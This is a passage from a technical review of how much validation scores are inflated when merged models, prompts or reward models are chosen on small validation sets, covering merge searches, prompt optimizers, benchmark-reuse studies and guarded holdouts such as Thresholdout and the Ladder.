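Each round uses validation scores twice, to fit the Gaussian process and to set the best score so far, and luck affects both. The formulas that Lee and colleagues give treat every score as exact, which is correct in the sense that a fixed merge always gets the same score on the same validation set. For the same reason, scoring a merge again can't show whether its first score was lucky. Merges with similar weights share most of that luck, so a group of high scores in one region doesn't confirm that the region is good.

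*Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* (Su and Geiping, 2025) reduced the amount of evaluation with a multi-fidelity search, which tests most merges on few examples and moves the promising ones to larger sets. The search for a better mathematics model had 500 trials, of which 263 used 100 problems, 152 used 300 and 85 used the full 1,000. This required 156,900 answers, compared with 500,000 if every trial had used the full set. A different statistical model, a random forest, guided the choice of which merges to try.

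Merge searches have much less freedom than the majority vote. If a team merges 16 checkpoints using weights that are multiples of 0.1 and sum to 1, there are 3,268,760 possible merges, and the team could list them all before scoring any. The fixed-list bound for that many candidates therefore covers any search among them, however adaptive. With 400 pairs, that bound is 15.3 points, compared with 10.2 for 100 candidates fixed in advance. If a team merges only two parents and considers 21 weights, any adaptive search has the same bound as scoring all 21.

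This protection weakens as the search gets more settings to adjust. Su and Geiping divided the network into 12 parts and let the search choose the parent models, merging method and settings for each part. People can also extend the list of possible candidates without noticing, for example by changing the training data after looking at the validation scores. The list then includes everything they might have tried in response to different scores.

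### Searches on small validation sets

*MERGE3* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) and *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also aim to make merge search work with little validation data. All five searches in the table merged language or text models that answer questions or solve tasks, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy.

| Search | Validation items per score | Merges scored | Separate test items |
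|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint recycling | Public benchmarks; 2,000 questions for the largest | 50 | Only from other tasks |
| DF-Merge | 384 to 8,000 for each of six tasks | 60 | Yes |
| Multi-fidelity search (mathematics) | 100, 300 or 1,000 | 500 | Yes, but related |
| MERGE3 | 20, 30, 50 or 100 | 175 | Yes |
| EvoGM | 50, 70 or 200 per task | 160 per task in its largest language-model test | Yes |

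MERGE3 uses the fewest items. An earlier evolutionary search scored 1,000 merges on 1,000 mathematics problems each, while MERGE3's smallest version used 20 problems. A raw score on 20 problems can take only 21 values and has a standard error of about 11 points at 34% accuracy. With 175 merges, choosing by raw score would be close to choosing at random.

Mencattini and colleagues therefore estimate each merge's score with item response theory, which test designers developed to compare people who answered different exam questions. The probability that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly is

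$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_i \cdot \gamma_m - \beta_i),$$

where $\gamma_m$ is a list of 15 numbers describing the model's abilities, $\alpha_i$ describes the abilities that the item requires, and $\beta_i$ is its difficulty. The item parameters come from public results of other models. The parents' abilities come from their own answers to the full dataset.

The key assumption is that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, $\lambda_1\gamma_1 + \lambda_2\gamma_2$. The merge answers 20 problems, and these answers determine the two weights. The formula then predicts the merge's answers to all the other problems, and the estimated score combines the 20 observed results with the predictions. Because the 20 answers determine only two numbers, the estimate is much less noisy than the raw score. It will be biased if abilities don't combine this way, which Mencattini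 and colleagues acknowledge can happen when the parents interfere with each other. In their tests on six existing merges, the method had smaller errors than raw scores or earlier versions of item response theory.

In Japanese mathematics, the merge chosen with 20 validation items solved 34% of the test problems, compared with 38% for those chosen with 30 or 50 items and 42% for the one chosen with 100. The earlier search, which used 1,000 items and tried 1,000 merges, produced a model that solved 49%. Small validation sets therefore seem to have led to worse choices, although the earlier search also tried nearly six times as many merges. On one consumer graphics card, the estimated search time is just over 10 hours with 20 items, 21 hours with 100, and 62 days for the earlier search. Going from 20 items to 100 thus added 8 points of accuracy and about 11 hours.

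The test problems didn't overlap with the validation items, but the researchers had already used the parent models' answers to them to estimate the parents' abilities. The effect is probably small, because the search received only 15 numbers per parent from those answers and never tested a merge on the test problems.

Khalifa and colleagues searched for merges of recycled checkpoints that did well on two or three chosen tasks. They then ran held-out tests on MT-Bench, which rates chatbot answers, and LBPP, a set of programming problems, to check whether the search had improved performance on the chosen tasks at the expense of others. They found no such tradeoff, but tests on different tasks can't show whether the search inflated scores on the chosen ones.

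As a simple baseline, the researchers also averaged the best checkpoint for one task with the best checkpoint for another, for each of three pairs of tasks. The search beat this baseline by 2.2, 1.2 and 0.6 points on the tasks it was optimizing. On LBPP, the two methods scored the same for all three pairs. On MT-Bench, the search was better for one pair, worse for another and almost the same for the third. The LBPP scores are consistent with a set of 161 problems, which would give a standard error of 3.6 points, so the LBPP comparison could easily miss a real difference.

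Luck could explain gains of this size. If two benchmarks have about 500 items each, a model's average score across them has a standard error of about 1.5 points at these accuracy levels. The best of 50 equally good merges would then beat their average by 2.1 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.6, or by 1.1 points if the correlation were 0.9. Testing on new items from the same tasks would have shown whether the gains were due to luck.

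Su and Geiping did use a second dataset for the same subject, searching on GSMPlus and testing on GSM8K. The merge scored 68.5% on GSM8K, compared with 64.2% for the best parent. But GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K problems, so the two sets are related. On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the same merge scored 10.4%, compared with 13.7% for that parent.

A small validation set is less harmful if the merges differ greatly in quality. Lee and colleagues repeated their search with 5% of the validation data, about 660 items in all and only 19 from the smallest task. In this single run, test accuracy came close to that of the full search. There was a large improvement to find, since the full search's merge scored 78.1% on the test sets, compared with 67.6% for plain averaging.

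EvoGM is the most adaptive of the five methods. It trains two small neural networks on the search history, one to turn low-scoring merge weights into high-scoring ones and the other to reverse the change. The first network then proposes new weights, which can be negative. After each round, the best merges replace the original models as parents. Each new merge is still a weighted sum of the original task vectors, so with ten original models, the search still has only ten numbers to adjust.

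Jiang and colleagues published both validation and test scores, including those of the unmerged base model. Across eight tasks, the base model averaged 37.8% on the validation items and 32.7% on the test items. It had not been selected from a list of candidates, so the validation items were apparently easier, and the fair comparison is between improvements over the base model. Searching separately for each task raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on validation items and 9.3 points on test items.

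Most of that gain came from GSM8K and a set of graph problems, where scores improved by around 25 points and the improvement carried over almost completely to the test items. On the other six tasks, scores rose by an average of 7.4 points on validation items but only 3.5 on test items. The largest gap was on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with only 70 validation questions, where the search raised the score by 15.8 points on those questions and 1.7 on the test questions.

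## How large the inflation is in practice

The merge searches in the previous section reported validation and test scores side by side, but none was designed to measure inflation. Hu and Tang ran the most thorough experiment so far that was. Instead of reward models, they chose among written instructions for language models, but the selection step was the same. They scored every candidate on a small set and kept the best.

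### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Each run starts with a language model, a task and a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." The loop then repeats the same steps for 20 generations:

1. The model sees the current instruction (the incumbent) with four mistakes made under it, and writes four new versions.
2. A program scores each version on $n$ selection items.
3. If the best version beats the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent. This rule is greedy acceptance.

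Each run compares about 80 rewrites over 20 generations, all on the same $n$ items. Another 600 items, kept out of the loop, are used to measure the accuracy of the accepted instructions. The tasks are TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents) and GSM8K. All three come with reference answers, so no judge adds label error.

In an exploratory first round, Hu and Tang showed the model mistakes from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model more to learn from. For the main study, they took the mistakes from a separate pool and fixed the design and five hypotheses in writing before the first run. They tested four settings with eight seeds each, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

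Results for greedy acceptance, in points:

| Setting | Inflation, $n=16$ | $n=64$ | $n=256$ | Real gain, $n=16$ | $n=64$ | $n=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in three settings and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Averaged over the settings, inflation fell by a factor of about 6.5. If all candidates were equally good, sixteen times as many items would cut inflation by a factor of 4, because the noise falls with the square root of $n$. If real differences between candidates were much larger than the noise, the factor would approach 16. The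 observed factor lies between the two, as the formula for a fixed list implies.

More than half of the inflation appeared in the first three generations. With 16 validation items, it averaged 7.6 points in those generations and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the chance error in the starting instruction's score.

Larger validation sets had a mixed effect on real gains. On TREC, going from 16 items to 256 added 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points and could easily be chance, and on Banking77 nothing helped. Measuring candidates more accurately helps only if some of them are real improvements, and most rewrites made things worse. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved on the incumbent.

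In the main study, a loop with 16 selection items on Banking77 raised the score on those items by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, well within the noise. A team watching the selection score would have seen steady progress that did not carry over to held-out data. The exploratory runs had suggested that such a loop could do real damage to held-out accuracy, but the main study did not confirm this.

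A one-sentence instruction leaves more room for improvement than a well-tuned pipeline does, so Hu and Tang also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction. With 16 items, the selection scores showed gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the selection scores showed gains of 6.0 and 3.6 points, of which 4.6 and 2.0 were real. They added half of the eight seeds after seeing the results of the first half, so the significance tests here are weaker evidence than those in the main study. The pattern is still worrying for a team that already has a good reward model and is looking for a few more points.

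### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang ran the same check on two published tools that improve prompts automatically. GEPA keeps a growing pool of prompts, rewrites them in response to failures on training examples, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions first, then uses Bayesian optimization to decide which ones to score. The table shows, in points, the gain measured on the validation set and the real gain on the 600 held-out items. The GEPA rows are for a budget of 1,000 scorings, where each scoring tests one prompt on one item.

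| Optimizer and task | Validation gain, 16 items | Real gain | Validation gain, 256 items | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 items, GEPA's validation gain was twice the real one. The chosen prompt's score was 14.1 points too high, and the starting prompt had happened to score about 5.5 points too low on the same 16 items, which added to the apparent gain. (GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on their published gains.)

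GEPA's real gain hardly depended on the size of the validation set. With a fixed number of scorings, a smaller set allows a much longer search. By 2,250 scorings, runs with 16 validation items had a pool of 91 prompts and runs with 256 had only 9, yet the real gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points. Similarly, in the earlier budget calculation, anything from 10 to 50 candidates produced about equally good winners.

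MIPROv2 is the cleaner test of selection because both arms drew on nearly identical lists of instructions and ran the same number of trials. On TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain, in all five seeds, but required sixteen times as much evaluation. The validation gains, 11.2 and 12.1 points, were too similar to show this difference. Many instructions also tied when the set had only 16 items. In three of the ten small-set runs, six to nine candidates shared the top score, and MIPROv2 returned the first of them, its starting prompt.

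### How a lucky incumbent blocks its successors

Reusing one set causes what Hu and Tang call lock-in. A new candidate must beat the incumbent's score, including the part due to luck. Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 70% but scores 77% on 64 selection items, a 7-point gap that is about the inflation found at that size. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 74% that shares none of this luck will score 74% on average, so greedy acceptance will usually reject it. If the rewrite inherits half of the luck, it will score 77.5% on average and have about an even chance of being accepted.

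The data are consistent with lock-in. With 16 items, a candidate's measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average when it replaced an incumbent selected on the same items. The model for fresh items implies 9.7 points. In runs with 256 items, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the last ten generations, while the share that beat it on held-out items fell only to 16%.

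This does not mean that lock-in blocked many valuable improvements, because most of the 16% were better by less than 1.8 points. That is about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so some were probably no better at all. Counting only improvements of more than 1.8 points lowers the share from 16% to 2.3%, close to the share accepted on the selection set.

Lock-in may even protect a loop whose proposals are mostly bad. In one small test on TREC, Hu and Tang drew 64 new selection items every generation instead of reusing the same set. The loop accepted twice as many rewrites, more of them harmful, and its real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the reused set. The test had only three seeds and fewer usable rewrites in the fresh-set runs, so it is at most weak evidence that fresh items alone won't fix a loop that accepts every apparent improvement.

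### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

If greedy acceptance keeps lucky candidates, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence. Hu and Tang tried three such rules:

- McNemar's test looks only at discordant items and accepts the candidate if it wins significantly more of them than it loses.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
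- The Bayes gate shrinks each measured gain, using a pilot study of how good rewrites usually are, and accepts the best candidate only if the shrunken gain is still positive.

None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though neither difference was significant. The study would probably have detected an average benefit from the gate of more than about 3 points. A smaller benefit is possible but unlikely, given the gate's confidence interval of −4.3 to +0.1 points.

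McNemar's test did worst on TREC, losing 7.4 points for the small model and 12.3 for the larger one. With 16 items, a candidate that loses no discordant item must win at least five to pass, a measured gain of 31 points. The test avoided harmful changes by accepting very few rewrites, only three across all 32 runs, compared with 69 under greedy acceptance.

Stricter rules did help with single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better by accepting a candidate in 8% of cases instead of 44%. This advantage disappeared over whole runs, plausibly because lock-in had already made greedy acceptance stricter and because a loop that rejects an early improvement cannot build on it. The gate also depends on its pilot, and it did significantly worse than greedy acceptance on GSM8K, where the pilot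 was a single run.

### Public test sets that survived heavy reuse

Older evidence from ImageNet seems to conflict with the claim that reusing test data inflates scores. Researchers tuned new image classifiers to score well on the same public images for almost a decade, which should have made the results badly misleading if the claim is right.

To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for the smaller benchmark CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model's accuracy was lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

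Tuning to the old images does not seem to have caused this large drop. If it had, the newest models should have dropped most, because they had the most opportunity to adapt, but newer models dropped less. Each point of improvement on the old images came with 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The leading ImageNet model's advantage over AlexNet, from 2012, grew from 26.4 points on the old images to 28.2 on the new ones.

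Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. To build the sets, they paid workers to pick out the images that showed a given object. Accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set when they used only the images that workers picked most often, and 12 points lower when they matched the original set's pick rate. So a seemingly minor choice in cleaning the data moved accuracy by 14 points, more than the drop on most models. The experiment can't rule out that reuse inflated every score by about the same amount, since that would leave the ranking unchanged.

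Even on ImageNet, it was uncertain which model was best. The model with the highest accuracy on the old images (82.9%) came third on the new ones, and the model that had been fourth (82.5%) came first, though both scored 72.2% on the new images after rounding. A set of 50,000 images can be large enough to separate good models from mediocre ones but too small to rank models with nearly equal accuracy.

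Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part that decides the final ranking. Because both parts come from the same source, harder examples can't explain a gap between them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences were within 2 points and were negative as often as positive. Averages over all submissions can hide inflation at the top, but among the best 10% of submissions the differences were still typically below 1 point.

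Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the split was not really random. The other four had very little test data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 100 and 209, and a set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably treat all five as outliers in a study of ordinary competitions, but the four with little test data are the most relevant cases for someone choosing reward models on a few hundred pairs. These cases don't prove that reuse caused the gaps, because small sets are noisy even without reuse and some of the gaps shrank among the best submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, which is 25 times the 400 pairs in Li and colleagues' merge search.

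### Similar models wear out a test set more slowly

Mania and colleagues attribute the small harm from so much reuse to overlap in the models' mistakes, which leaves fewer independent chances of a misleading score. In their proof, they group the candidates around a few reference models, apply the union bound to the references, and add a correction for how often the other candidates disagree with them.

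Mania and colleagues also trained 320 versions of one image classifier with random settings and saved ten checkpoints of each. The usable checkpoints agreed far more than their accuracies alone would imply. For the 20 models from the automated CIFAR-10 search, they calculate that this kind of agreement allows testing about ten times as many models at the same risk of error. The factor would be in the tens of thousands if the models' mistakes were independent on the images that at least one model gets wrong, but they acknowledge that real models don't quite fit this assumption.

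This helps less with small sets. With 400 pairs and a 5% failure rate, the general theorem can't guarantee an error below 13.6 points, however similar the candidates are. The ordinary union bound is tighter, at 12.7 points for 10,000 candidates. The ImageNet results come from sharper numerical calculations and use 50,000 images.

### Why the two results don't conflict

Set size explains most of the difference. At the average ImageNet accuracy of 75.6%, a score on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.19 points. The top score among 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would be inflated by only about 0.6 points. At the same accuracy, a score on 16 items has a standard error of nearly 11 points. Theory therefore predicts almost no inflation on ImageNet and very large inflation in Hu and Tang's smallest loops, which matches the experimental results.

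Similarity between candidates matters much less than validation set size. An error correlation of 0.6 reduces the noise that affects selection by about 37%, whereas going from 50,000 items to 16 multiplies it by 56. Rewrites of one instruction share many of their mistakes, yet the inflation was still 13 to 20 points.

Similarity between candidates also has to be weighed against how much their accuracy really differs. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, so luck could barely change their overall order, whereas merges of the same two parents may differ by only a point or two.

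The remaining factor is how directly the score guides the search. An image researcher typically trains on separate data, changes the design partly for reasons unrelated to the last test result, and publishes only what beats the previous best. GEPA uses its validation scores more directly, to decide which prompts to build on and which one to return, and merge searches such as *MERGE³* use their scores just as directly.

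Hu and Tang's results give a rough idea of how much inflation increases when the search follows the validation score closely. They applied their formula for a fixed list to the final pool of prompts. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, presumably because the validation set had also shaped the pool. For MIPROv2, which fixes its list in advance, the formula was about right or too high. Following the score closely therefore seems to have made inflation up to twice as large here, which is serious but far from the worst case that the majority-vote attack produces.

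### How far this carries over to reward models

The statistics are the same for reward models, since each pair is also scored 0 or 1 and the candidate with the highest average is selected. If inflation kept falling at a similar rate beyond 256 items, loops like Hu and Tang's would inflate scores by about 2 points at 400 items, and by 3 to 4 in the worst setting. This is encouragingly close to the 1.5 to 3.8 points estimated earlier for the 58 merged reward models, though both estimates depend on assumptions about how much the candidates' errors overlap.

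The inflation could be different for reward models for several reasons. Rewriting an instruction often changes many answers and usually makes the model worse, whereas a small change in merge weight may alter only a few verdicts. If two equally good merges disagree on 4% of pairs, the difference between their scores on 400 pairs has a standard error of 1 point, compared with 2.7 points if they disagree on 30%. *HR-Merge* (2026), a method for refining merged language models, chooses the strength of the refinement on validation data, with zero strength as one of the options. It uses how often the refined and unrefined models disagree to bound the possible loss on test data, but the bound can't guarantee a gain.

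Lock-in is probably weaker for merges. A merge that contains the incumbent shares many of its judgments, so much of the same luck inflates its score. This makes it easier for the merge to replace the incumbent, but much of the inflation remains in the selected model's score. No one seems to have tested this.

Reward models also avoid the noise that comes from generating text. When Hu and Tang repeated the same starting instruction on GSM8K, up to 9.8% of answers changed between right and wrong across runs, because server load slightly altered the model's calculations. A reward model writes no text, so these tiny numerical differences can change which response scores higher only when the two scores are nearly equal. Machine-labelled pairs would add label error, though, which Hu and Tang's tasks avoided.

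Two further results suggest that unstable choices are common in this kind of work. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of merging prompts (text, not model weights) on five tasks with two models. For all ten combinations of task and model, at least one of the nine beat not merging. This would happen by luck about 35% of the time if the nine methods and not merging were all equally good and their errors were independent, because not merging would then come first only one time in ten for each combination. They also found that results without merging varied by 3 to 5 points between seeds on the noisier tasks, and that the best merge setting often changed with the seed.

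The other case comes from reinforcement learning. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training language models on a small budget, Verma (2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. This is a single anecdote and concerns trained models rather than reward models, but *DogeRM* relied on an even smaller set of 32 mathematics pairs.

### The missing experiment

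No published study seems to have measured inflation directly on reward models chosen with a small validation set. The experiment would be fairly cheap. A team could use the 16,038 human-labeled pairs in Frick and colleagues' benchmark like this:

1. Collect about 100 candidates from real training runs and merges, none of which used these pairs.
2. Score every candidate once on all the pairs, and save which pairs each one gets right.
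3. Draw 400 pairs at random, keeping pairs from the same prompt together, and select the top scorer.
4. Measure that candidate on the remaining pairs. The difference between the two scores is the inflation, and the distance to the best candidate on the remaining pairs estimates the accuracy lost by choosing wrongly.
5. Repeat 1,000 times, then do the same with 100 and 1,600 pairs.

Scoring would take nearly all the compute, because steps 3 to 5 reuse the saved results. At the speed Malik and colleagues report for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scoring 100 candidates would take roughly 60 GPU-hours. With more than 15,000 pairs left over, each held-out score would have a standard error of about 0.35 points. The earlier formulas predict inflation of 2.8 points with 400 pairs if true accuracies have a spread of 1 point and errors have a correlation of 0.6. That inflation is large enough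 relative to the standard error that the results could clearly contradict the formulas. Relabeling the same pairs with a judge and repeating the selection would show how much label error adds to the inflation.

This design covers only a fixed list. To measure adaptive reuse, the team would have to run complete merge searches, each with its own selection pairs, and compare them with equally many merges chosen at random. *Mergenetic* (2025), an open-source library for evolutionary merging, already saves intermediate results during the search, then rebuilds the best merges and tests them on unseen data. The team would need to add held-out scores for the other merges and repeat each search with several seeds, as Hu and Tang did.

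Some teams may already have part of the data needed to estimate the inflation. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that practitioners often search on small validation subsets and then check the top candidates on full benchmarks. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models that select responses across many prompts, chooses models on one part of its data and evaluates them on the other. In both cases, a team could estimate the inflation by publishing the winner's score on the selection data next to its score on the evaluation data, provided both sets contain the same kind of examples.

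## Answering from a guarded holdout: the reusable holdout and the Ladder

The majority-vote attack shows that a team can overfit a validation set using only its scores. A guarded holdout limits this overfitting by keeping some labeled pairs behind a program that scores candidates on them and controls how much each answer reveals. The program may add noise, repeat the old best score until a candidate clearly beats it, or answer only "pass" or "fail".

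### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, an algorithm that compares two sets of pairs, an open set (the training set, in the paper) and a holdout. The team may do anything with the open set but never sees the holdout. The team chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. $\mathrm{Lap}(b)$ denotes the Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$.

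1. Draw $\gamma$ from $\mathrm{Lap}(2\sigma)$ and set the working threshold to $\hat T = T + \gamma$.
2. Receive a candidate. If the budget is below 1, refuse to answer.
3. Compute the candidate's accuracy on the open set, $s^{\text{open}}$, and on the holdout, $s^{\text{hold}}$. Draw $\eta$ from $\mathrm{Lap}(4\sigma)$.
4. If $|s^{\text{hold}} - s^{\text{open}}| \le \hat T + \eta$, return $s^{\text{open}}$.
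5. Otherwise, return $s^{\text{hold}} + \xi$, with $\xi$ drawn from $\mathrm{Lap}(\sigma)$. Reduce the budget by 1 and draw a new $\gamma$ for the threshold.
6. Go back to step 2.

(The paper's introduction describes the answer in step 5 as a noisy training mean, but the algorithm and its proof use the holdout mean.)

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a candidate scores 76% on the open set and 74.5% on the holdout, the reusable holdout will usually return 76%. The team could have calculated this itself, so it learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If the candidate instead scores 69% on the holdout, the reusable holdout will usually return a score near 69%, and the team will have one fewer such answer left.

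An honest team can therefore ask very many questions, because only disagreements between the training set and the holdout count against the limit. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size.

### How noise prevents overfitting

Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to publish statistics without exposing anyone's personal data. A randomized algorithm $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set $O$ of possible answers,

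$$P(M(S) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(S') \in O).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, replacing one pair in the holdout makes any answer at most about 5% more likely. To overfit, the team would have to adapt a candidate to the particular pairs in the holdout, and the answers hardly depend on any one of them.

The noise level determines $\varepsilon$. Replacing one of $n$ pairs changes an accuracy by at most $1/n$, which changes the density of $\mathrm{Lap}(\sigma)$ noise by a factor of at most $e^{1/(\sigma n)}$. Each noisy answer therefore adds $1/(\sigma n)$ to $\varepsilon$. The threshold test adds the same amount each time it finds a disagreement, and nothing when it doesn't. These costs add up even if later questions depend on earlier answers, so a whole run has

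$$\varepsilon = \frac{2B}{\sigma n}.$$

Anything the team calculates from the answers is just as private as the answers themselves, including a new candidate. Dwork and colleagues show that if $\varepsilon \le \tau$, a candidate built this way satisfies

$$P\big(s^{\text{hold}} - b \ge \tau\big) \le 3e^{-\tau^2 n},$$

where $b$ is its accuracy on unlimited new pairs with the same kind of labels. For a candidate chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives $e^{-2\tau^2 n}$. Apart from the factor of 3, the reused holdout protects as well as a fresh set of half the size. The rule for the team is simple, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains: reach the holdout only through a suitable differentially private algorithm.

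### Fewer possible answers

A second argument, based on description length, works without added noise. It applies the earlier union bound to every candidate the team could have built, and there are at most as many of these as possible sequences of answers. Exact scores allow $(n+1)^{k-1}$ sequences, but a program that nearly always gives the same answer allows far fewer. For example, one hundred yes-or-no answers can form $2^{100}$ sequences (about $10^{30}$), but only 5,051 of these contain at most two "no" answers.

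Dwork and colleagues also combine the two arguments using a measure called max-information. If the answers carry at most $k$ bits of it, a bad outcome is at most $2^k$ times as likely as it would be with a fresh holdout. A team can therefore use noisy scores for some questions and yes-or-no answers for others, and still bound the total risk.

### An experiment with nothing to find

To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated a training set and a holdout of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlations with the label had the same sign on both sets and were at least one standard error from zero on both, then built a classifier in which the $k$ strongest attributes voted.

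With an ordinary holdout and $k = 500$, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. The majority-vote formula explains this number, since it gives $\Phi(1.53\sqrt{500/10{,}000})$, or 63%. The voters' average lead is 1.53 standard errors here, compared with 0.80 on the validation set in the attack on preference pairs, because the analyst discarded every attribute below one standard error.

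With Thresholdout set to a threshold of 4 points and a noise setting of 1 point, the classifier essentially did not overfit the holdout. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever it is within 4 points of the holdout score.

In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, enough for a perfect analyst to reach about 61% accuracy. Thresholdout did not stop the simulated analyst from finding a good classifier. The researchers used Gaussian noise and smaller parameter values than their proof requires, so the experiment shows that the method can work in practice, but not that the guarantee applies at this size.

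### The Ladder

A team that wants only the best candidate doesn't need an accurate score for every one. Blum and Hardt use this to design a simpler guard, the Ladder, for competition leaderboards. It has one parameter, the step size $\eta$, and reports

$$R_t = \begin{cases} s_t \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } s_t > R_{t-1} + \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

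Suppose the Ladder uses a step of 2 points and four candidates score 72.1, 73.6, 74.3 and 73.0%. It reports 72, 72, 74 and 74%. The team never learns that the second candidate scored above the first, or that the fourth scored below the third.

The reported score can rise at most about $1/\eta$ times, however many candidates the team submits. To describe the whole history, it is enough to list when each rise happened and what the new score was. This limits the number of possible histories after $t$ submissions to $(4t/\eta)^{1/\eta+2}$, and the union bound gives

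$$P\Big(\big|\max_{i \le t} b_i - R_t\big| > \varepsilon + \eta\Big) \le \exp\!\Big(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\big)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an error margin, not the privacy parameter. A small step makes the report more precise but allows more histories. With the best step size, the error shrinks like $(\log(tn)/n)^{1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many pairs. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved this with a randomized version whose error shrinks like $n^{-0.4}$, so halving it takes less than six times as many. The paper also showed that any further improvement would mean progress on the general problem of adaptive estimation, which had been stalled for years. Even for a list fixed in advance, no method can do better than $\sqrt{\log(t)/n}$, where halving the error takes four times as many pairs.

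In practice, $\eta$ is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own step. It accepts a new best score only if the lead exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two candidates. With 400 preference pairs, of which 15% are discordant, that standard error is 1.9 points. The rule amounts to a significance test at roughly the 15% level with no correction for repeated testing, and Blum and Hardt describe it as mainly a heuristic.

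The Ladder held up well against the majority-vote attack on 4,000 random labels, even against an adapted version that combined only the submissions that had raised the score. The reported score was no more inflated than the best score from the same number of random submissions would be. Each rise makes the next one harder, so the attacker gets only about $\log k$ useful answers from $k$ submissions.

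Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's, and only a few nearby entries in the top ten changed places. The competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it helps. They suggest that the Ladder may also explain why heavy reuse of a holdout is often harmless. Researchers who check a test score only to see whether they have clearly beaten the record are, in effect, already using a Ladder.

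### Pass or fail

A program can reveal even less by answering only yes or no. SparseValidate, also from Dwork and colleagues, lets the team ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a candidate's holdout accuracy is more than 4 points below its open-set score. The program stops after $m$ questions or after $B$ answers that signal a problem. If each question would raise a false alarm with probability at most $\beta$ on fresh data, the probability that a given question in an adaptive sequence raises one is at most $m^B\beta$.

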